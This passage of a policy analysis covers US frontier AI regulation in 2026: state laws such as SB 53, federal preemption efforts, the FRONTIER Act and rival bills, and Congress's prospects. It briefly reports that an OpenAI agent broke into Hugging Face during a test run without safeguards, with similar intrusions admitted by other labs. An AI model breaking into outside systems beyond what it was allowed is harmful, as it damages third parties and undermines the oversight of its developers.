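Outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous totals each year. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because an event must cause a lot of harm before it counts.

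### The attempts to displace state law

The first serious attempt at preemption came in 2025, before any of these laws existed. The House put a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (Hung 2026). Hung points out that this went well beyond removing conflicts between state laws, since it would have barred the laws altogether. Congress offered no federal rules in their place.

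Senate negotiators tried shortening the moratorium to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had favoured the moratorium joined the majority once they knew it would fail. Still, neither party wanted to be seen defending a decade without state rules, and Republican leaders failed to revive the idea in that year's defence bill.

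Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose any federal broadband money left over after building networks. The order relies on judges to strike down the laws and on states to back down.

Colorado did back off from a law it passed in 2024 on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. According to Broadband Breakfast, Colorado replaced it before any court had ruled, and the new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The lawsuits weren't the only cause, since Polis had doubted the original law from the day he signed it and businesses had lobbied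 against it for two years. Because no judge decided the case, it gives little guidance on how SB 53 would fare in court.

In a March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework did not change anyone's legal duties.

The Federal Trade Commission took a more inventive approach. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that would apply the doctrine of implied or conflict preemption to laws like Colorado's, to the extent that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Under this doctrine, federal law can override a state law even if Congress never said it would, when a company can't obey both or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

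The theory is hard to apply to SB 53 because there is no federal rule on frontier safety plans for it to contradict. The commission enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair practices, and a developer can publish a truthful safety plan without deceiving anyone. A court might still accept the theory for a state law that made a company's model give misleading answers, but the frontier laws don't require that.

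### A Republican bill that a Republican White House opposed

The administration has had more success by discouraging bills before they pass. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former sales manager at Google, introduced HB 286 in 2026. Much like SB 53, it would have made large developers publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and let whistleblowers sue. It went further than SB 53 by also requiring a child protection plan from large developers whose chatbots had a million monthly users, if minors were likely to use the service.

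The bill cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill died in the Senate, and Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. The letter contained no legal threat that a court could review, but their president's opposition was apparently enough to sway Utah's Republican legislators.

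The White House opposed HB 286 even though Executive Order 14365 had proposed a national standard that would leave state child safety laws in place. The bill's child safety provisions did not save it, perhaps because it also imposed duties that the administration disliked.

Fiefia doesn't seem to have suffered for it. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027. He also signed a letter opposing federal preemption from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. U.S. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Many Republicans distrust large technology companies or want to protect their states' powers, and some side with Democrats against their own president on preemption.

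### Ceilings and floors

Congress can displace state law in two ways. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from going beyond the federal rule. For example, a state generally can't require food labels to carry a nutrition panel different from the federal one. Congress can also set a floor, which lets states add to the federal rule but not go below it. Many states, for example, set a minimum wage higher than the federal one.

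The bills by Obernolte and Trahan have moved from one to the other.

| Version | Effect on state law | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft | No state law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting | No end date in the official summary |
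| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | More protective state laws survive; weaker ones give way | Full text not yet public |

The June draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to a document from Trahan's office described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. It would also have displaced a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. The Future of Privacy Forum foresaw trouble with the word "development". A state chatbot law might seem to regulate only use, but a company that had to retrain its model to comply could argue that the law regulated development.

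Section 9 of the July bill avoids much of this problem by listing the subjects that states may not regulate. The training data law would probably survive, as it has little to do with catastrophic risk. States would also keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what they buy. Control over purchasing could matter more than it seems, because California could require developers to pass a stricter audit before it would buy their models.

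The word "new" in section 9 could cause an expensive lawsuit. It might refer to obligations beyond those in the federal Act, or to laws that states pass after the Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, which suggests the first meaning. But a judge who relied on the ordinary meaning of the text could decide that a law from 2025 isn't new.

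A hypothetical case shows what a developer would have to do under each version. A state requires developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours, and the federal law allows 72. Corvane discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that someone has stolen a model's weights, which both laws treat as a serious incident.

| | Deadline for the state report | Deadline for the federal report |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling | None, because the state rule is void | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
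| Federal floor | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| Federal law with no preemption clause | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m. |

The last two rows are the same because Corvane can obey both laws by reporting early, so there is no conflict for a court to resolve. Even under a ceiling, Corvane might have to notify the state if the thief had also taken customers' personal details, because the state's ordinary data breach law would still apply.

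Under a federal floor, the strictest state in effect sets the standard for the country. Corvane would have to establish the basic facts within a day wherever the theft took place, and it would probably send federal officials the same report on Tuesday. This adds little burden when state rules differ only in their deadlines. The burden is greater when the rules differ in kind. If two states required audits by incompatible methods, for instance, a floor would leave both requirements in place.

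If the federal deadline were the shorter one and California's were its real 15 days, the state rule would give way under either a ceiling or Trahan's floor, and Corvane would report to the federal government by Thursday. California officials might then hear nothing unless their attorney general had signed up to receive federal reports. New York's law provides for this. Its new office may accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least about as strict, but the developer must send the office a copy at the same time. California and Illinois have similar arrangements, so the three states have already offered a way to avoid duplicate reports without preemption.

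If federal law sets only a floor, someone must decide which law is "more protective", and the answer isn't always obvious. New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act allows $1 million per day, so the federal fine exceeds New York's on the fourth day. The state law defines "large" companies by revenue, while the federal bill also uses AI spending, so each covers some companies that the other doesn't. If a judge compared the two laws as a whole, New York might lose its stricter provisions. Comparing them provision by provision would keep those but lead to more lawsuits. Congress should specify which comparison to use and who makes it.

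### The cost of fifty rulebooks

The first argument for a ceiling is that AI's risks don't stop at state lines, as Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is as dangerous in Ohio as in Oregon. Voters in Ohio also have no say over a California law that everyone's models have to follow. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

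Matt Schruers, whose trade association CCIA represents large technology companies, warns about conflicting laws. He gives the example of online safety, where some laws require a site to verify users' ages and others restrict the personal information it would need to do so. He argues that small businesses would find such conflicts hardest to manage and might leave some states. Separate state rules could also create a security problem. If every state received confidential reports about weaknesses in frontier models, spies could target fifty state offices, some of which would have poor defences.

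In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws in favor of a single standard would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Those assumptions are hard to meet. Federal taxes bring in about 17% of national output, so $561 billion in extra revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output. That is close to 1% of likely US output over the decade. State laws would have to slow AI adoption a great deal to reduce output by that much.

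The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law. Wagener counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted. Of those enacted, only SB 53 was aimed at frontier developers. Even if the estimate were right, it would be almost no guide to the cost of making a few very large companies publish safety plans.

State laws still differ little for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same template, and Latham & Watkins expects a developer that already complies in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the laws an emerging patchwork, and later states may not follow the template as closely, but conflict between state laws is still mostly a forecast. California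 and Illinois seem to share the concern about conflicting rules, at least at the local level, because both statutes stop their own cities from making competing ones.

Data breach laws show what happens when every state writes its own rules. California passed the first in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one, with different deadlines and different definitions of personal information. Companies complain about these laws and pay lawyers to keep track of them, but still do business in every state. Congress has debated a national law for most of the time since 2002 but has never passed one.

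### States as a safeguard

That history is also the best argument against preempting state laws. If Congress had barred state breach laws in 2003 while it worked on a better federal one, Americans might have waited more than twenty years for any general right to know that someone had stolen their data. Fiefia argues that states acted on AI because Congress didn't, and he calls even a three-year freeze like the one in the June draft "a lifetime in AI".

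The federal duties in the July bill would not apply from the first day. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that its preemption clause would take effect at once, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. In the earlier example, if the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027 and section 9 displaced existing laws that day, Corvane's duty under SB 53 to publish and follow a safety plan would end immediately, and its federal duty to have a plan would start a year later. During that year, the world's most advanced developers would have less binding law on safety plans than they have today. Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, would never happen, and Corvane's first federal audit report would arrive in January 2029.

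Defenders of state law, including Fiefia, often call the states "laboratories of democracy". The description is partly right, because states can show whether a duty is workable. California has shown that developers can publish safety plans without leaving the state, and if Illinois's audits go ahead, they will show whether enough competent auditors exist before Congress relies on them nationally. But if Corvane follows the strictest state's law everywhere, nobody can observe what happens without that law, so the states can't provide the comparison an experiment needs.

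State officials can also enforce a law that federal officials would rather ignore. The July bill offers the states this role in return, letting any state attorney general who opts in sue a developer for breaking the federal rules and seek up to $1 million a day. Fifty states enforcing one set of rules might deter Corvane more than three sets of rules with small fines. But the states could not add a duty that Congress had overlooked, such as protection for whistleblowers, if a court decided that section 9 barred it.

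The two sides are closer on frontier models than on AI in general. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who has opposed every attempt at preemption since December 2025, told the same panel that a strong enough federal law could serve as a common standard, with courts resolving any direct conflicts. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake" wasn't the aim. A federal ceiling on state rules would give Butler and Schruers much of what they want if it covered only catastrophic risk, matched the strictest state duties and displaced each state rule only when its federal replacement took effect. It would still prevent states from responding to dangers Congress had not foreseen, so it should have an expiry date.

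## The prospects for a federal law

The dispute over ceilings and floors matters only if Congress passes a law on frontier developers, which it had not done by early December 2026. The odds of a law passing improved considerably during the year. The November election made it easier to pass a strong bill through both houses, but harder to write one that President Trump would sign.

### Accidents, warnings and an election

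Officials began to take the danger more seriously before the summer's accidents. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The administration had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks, and Mythos's hacking abilities made that harder to do.

The attack on Hugging Face then gave legislators a victim to cite. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI said its own agent was responsible and that the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Anthropic and Google later admitted to similar intrusions, so legislators could not treat the attack as one company's mistake.

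Rob Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon did most to build support in Congress. Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin is an advocate who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. But Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* also describes a "sudden groundswell" in favour of federal action after OpenAI's disclosure.

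Some developers slowed down on their own. OpenAI delayed its newest model in late September over safety concerns. Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). These delays weaken the claim that American companies can't spare a few weeks because of China, but they also let opponents of a law argue that the companies already restrain themselves.

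The same companies have asked for rules. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework calls for severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government purchases, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding outline. He proposed risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it in-house, independent tests, backed by government power to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators working inside each company. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. These requests are partly self-interested, since companies that already take such precautions gain if their competitors must too. But they make it harder for legislators to argue that rules would ruin the industry.

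On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Crowell & Moring, apparently citing the same poll, reports that 56% called them a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

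That question combined AI with data centres, so the answers don't show how many voters feared a rogue model and how many objected to higher electricity bills. The group concerned about bills was probably large, because voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue in the election.

### From the June draft to Trahan's revision

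The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The Washington Examiner called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it displaced so much state law.

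The draft's length was also a problem, since it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena reports that the sponsors split it into parts. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the rules for frontier developers went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act.

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. The timing was partly luck, because they had based the bill on the June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, and it was more closely connected to the attack. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented it as a response. The FRONTIER Act started with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan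 bill to set national rules for advanced AI*) and had 11 from both parties by mid-November.

Pressure for a vote grew in September. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans, including both sponsors, wrote to House leaders and asked them to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The same day, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December.

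Limits on state law were the main thing the bill offered Republicans and the industry. Because of the election, Trahan will no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House from January. On 19 November she published a summary of a version that would let stricter state laws survive. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The July bill will expire with the present Congress on 3 January 2027, so she would have to introduce the new version as a new bill. It would probably go to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where she sits and her party will have the majority.

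Congress can move quickly on a related subject when both sides get something. Senators introduced a bill on energy and infrastructure permits in September, and the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November. The House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December and sent it to the president, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *National permitting reform bill passes final vote* (2026). The bill would speed up large energy projects and make data centres pay for the energy they use, as Denver7's *Some Colorado lawmakers, preservation experts disapprove of recently passed federal permitting bill* explains. Technology companies would get faster construction in exchange for a new cost. The FRONTIER Act would have given them relief from state laws, but Trahan's revision removes most of that relief.

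### Two SAFE AI Acts and other rivals

On the same day as Trahan's summary, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). Frontier developers would have to maintain safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models, and outsiders would check their work, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government could seek civil penalties and stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections.

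The outline is close in substance to Trahan's revision, but it has a Republican sponsor who accepts a federal floor. Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", nine months after the White House helped defeat a safety bill in her state. The sponsors have not yet introduced a bill, and Beyer said they were still seeking comments from experts and consulting the relevant committees.

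Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act targets AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, according to Capitol Releases. A short summary can make it sound like a frontier safety bill because it would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Warner introduced it on 21 July with one Republican cosponsor, as AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026) records.

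Warner's plans for frontier models are in other bills. His Secure AI Development Act, introduced the same day, would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, and Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that he wanted the government's tests to be mandatory. He later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked a Warner safety bill in the Senate (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Senators can pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects, but a single objection defeats the attempt.

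Other senators have been negotiating a bill that both parties could support. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Reuters described a bipartisan bill, possibly a version of the same one, whose backers ranged from Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, to Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Warner called that bill well-intentioned but complained that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened.

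In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing it. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November.

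The number of bills shows that there is real interest in regulation, but also that its supporters have not agreed on a single bill. Trahan, Jacobs and Lieu want fairly similar things, and they could probably combine their proposals if each were willing to share the credit.

### Four senators or eleven

A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House if every member votes. In the Senate, opponents can usually keep a debate going until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, a tactic called the filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house.

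| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None; 41 Democrats could vote no |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11, a quarter of Senate Republicans |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31, or 18% of House Republicans |

The table assumes that every member votes and, except in the first row, that every Democrat votes yes. Each Senate Democrat who voted no would require one more Republican yes. The Senate's 60-vote rule can stop even a very popular bill. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but Senate Democrats then blocked it on a 57-to-43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

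Winning the votes of four Republican senators looks achievable. Wiblin names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among those who have led the push for action, and Cruz's support for the negotiated bill suggests that other Republicans might accept a bill that limits state law.

Overriding a veto would be much harder. At least six House Republicans have signed the September letter or sponsored a frontier bill: Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Brian Fitzpatrick, Moran, Maloy and Lawler. Even if all six were in the next House and backed the same bill, its supporters would need 25 more.

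Trump will be president throughout the next Congress. He has said he opposes "globalist regulation" of AI, and Wiblin describes him as opposed to slowing frontier AI development and to any binding rules. Many Republicans follow his lead. Representative Roger Williams of Texas told Reuters that he wanted to avoid "too much government drama" and let companies compete first.

Trump opposes slowing AI, but he wouldn't necessarily veto every bill. Reporting a break-in delays a developer very little, and the charter of his Super Intelligence Force proposes examining whether to require such reports. The White House has also asked Congress for a national standard, but it wants that standard to replace state laws, a concession that Trahan, Jacobs and Lieu now refuse. Trump might sign a modest reporting law that also limited state regulation, but many Democrats would vote against it.

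### Public opinion, money and committee chairs

The public supports regulation. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. In another poll, 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He doesn't name the pollsters, and people often support "safety rules" in a poll without caring enough for the issue to decide their vote. The near-agreement between the parties is still unusual, and it gives Republicans who break with Trump on AI some protection with their own voters.

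The technology industry has more money than its critics, but it has lost several recent fights. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the July bill, and CCIA was not among them. CCIA wants a single national set of rules, so it has less to gain from her revision.

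The AI industry is funding candidates on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These figures are early, and the Democratic victory was too broad to credit to either group. The money may matter more in the next primaries, where a few million dollars can threaten the seat of a member who votes against a group's position.

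Safety groups want a law but disagree about what they would accept. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the July bill improved on the June draft but still asked for critical changes. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to stop the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe, according to Lau and colleagues. Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, responded to Amodei's outline by saying that laws are better than blog posts.

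Labour unions also opposed the June draft. Besides catastrophes, they are concerned about jobs and bargaining power. According to Broadband Breakfast, Jayapal's charter proposal addresses both by giving a union representative a seat on each company's board and requiring companies to bargain with their workers. Adding such terms to a safety bill could win over some Democrats but would almost certainly lose the four Republican senators the bill needs.

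Committee rivalry could cause as much delay as the lobbyists. The FRONTIER Act is before Energy and Commerce and the Kill Switch Act is before Homeland Security, while Gottheimer's bill went to both Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the panel to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports one.

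A special panel would help only if it could write legislation, which many such panels cannot do. The House created one with that power in 2002. It combined the work of several permanent committees into a single bill, which created the Department of Homeland Security and became law within six months. Jeffries could do the same for AI, but he would have to take the subject away from chairs who have waited years for their posts.

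### How quickly Congress acts after a shock

Congress has sometimes passed major regulation soon after a scandal or disaster. The last column of the table adds each law's delay to the date of OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026.

| Shock | Law | Delay | Same delay after the OpenAI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 30 July 2002 | 8 months | March 2027 |
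| Withdrawal of thalidomide in West Germany, late November 1961 | Kefauver-Harris drug amendments, 10 October 1962 | 10 months | June 2027 |
| Failure of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, 21 July 2010 | 22 months | May 2028 |

All three dates fall within the next Congress, but these examples are selective because each shock led to a law. A list of shocks that didn't would be much longer. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Around 90% of Americans supported background checks for more gun buyers, but the leading proposal got 54 votes in the Senate the following April, six short of the 60 it needed. Two decades of data breaches haven't led to a national data breach law either.

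The harm was also far greater in the three successful cases. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Enron's collapse wiped out employees' retirement savings, and millions of people lost their jobs in the financial crisis. The AI accidents of 2026 were warnings by comparison, so opponents of a federal law can more easily wait for public concern to fade.

In each case the president was also willing to sign. Barack Obama had asked for the Dodd-Frank reforms, and his party controlled both houses. George W. Bush was less enthusiastic about strict accounting rules, and by the summer of 2002 the stronger Senate bill was uncertain to pass. On 25 June the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0 three weeks later, and Bush signed the final law on 30 July. Wiblin expects a federal AI law to need a similar second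 shock. He guesses that only a demonstration at least as alarming as this year's would change Trump's mind or produce the votes to override his veto.

The drug amendments show the value of having a bill ready. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly over high prices. Opponents had badly weakened his bill by July 1962, when Americans learned how narrowly they had avoided thalidomide. Congress then strengthened the bill and passed it within three months.

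### A narrow law, a rider or a stalemate

A narrow law would contain the duties that the rival bills share, mainly safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. Whistleblower protection might be added with little political difficulty, since Wiblin sees signs that very large majorities support it. He sees similar signs for incident reporting and perhaps for shutdown powers.

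The dispute over state law could still defeat a narrow bill unless both sides accept a limited, temporary federal ceiling on state rules. The safety advocates most worried about the near future have a reason to consider one, because they would have to wait until at least 2029 for a president who would sign a stronger bill. Wiblin thinks AI systems could fully automate AI research as early as 2027.

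Supporters could also attach a provision to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill or a government funding bill. Wiblin argues that presidents find such bills hard to veto. Trump did veto the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it left websites' Section 230 protection in place. Congress overrode him within ten days, with more than 80 votes in the Senate. Many Republicans who would never have defied him over a technology law alone voted to override him to protect the defence budget.

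Money for testing is the easiest thing to add to a defence bill. CAISI gets about $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and the June draft would have raised that to $100 million. Extra funding would impose no duties on developers, but it would let the government run tests that a later law could make compulsory. Incident reporting might fit too, because stolen model weights and attacks on power grids are security matters. Congressional leaders negotiate defence bills largely in private, so the industry could also use them to get limits on state law, as its allies tried in 2025.

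If neither succeeds, the states will keep setting the rules. On 18 November Governor Newsom published recommendations that go well beyond California's current law. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could also cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to the plan. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so California's ideas could spread to more states.

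Congress could still investigate AI developers if legislation stalls. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena documents and make executives testify under oath without Trump's consent. Wiblin wants them to ask what models the companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld any safety test results because they were embarrassing. Committees can't order a developer to fix anything, but the answers would give legislators some of the information that regulators lack.

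If any binding federal duty passes before 2029, it seems most likely to be a modest provision in a larger bill, because that would require the least support from Trump. A licensing requirement or a limit on recursive self-improvement would probably pass only if Trump changed his mind or a serious accident changed the minds of several dozen Republicans. Such an accident would leave little time for careful drafting, so Congress would probably start from whichever bill was already fully drafted.
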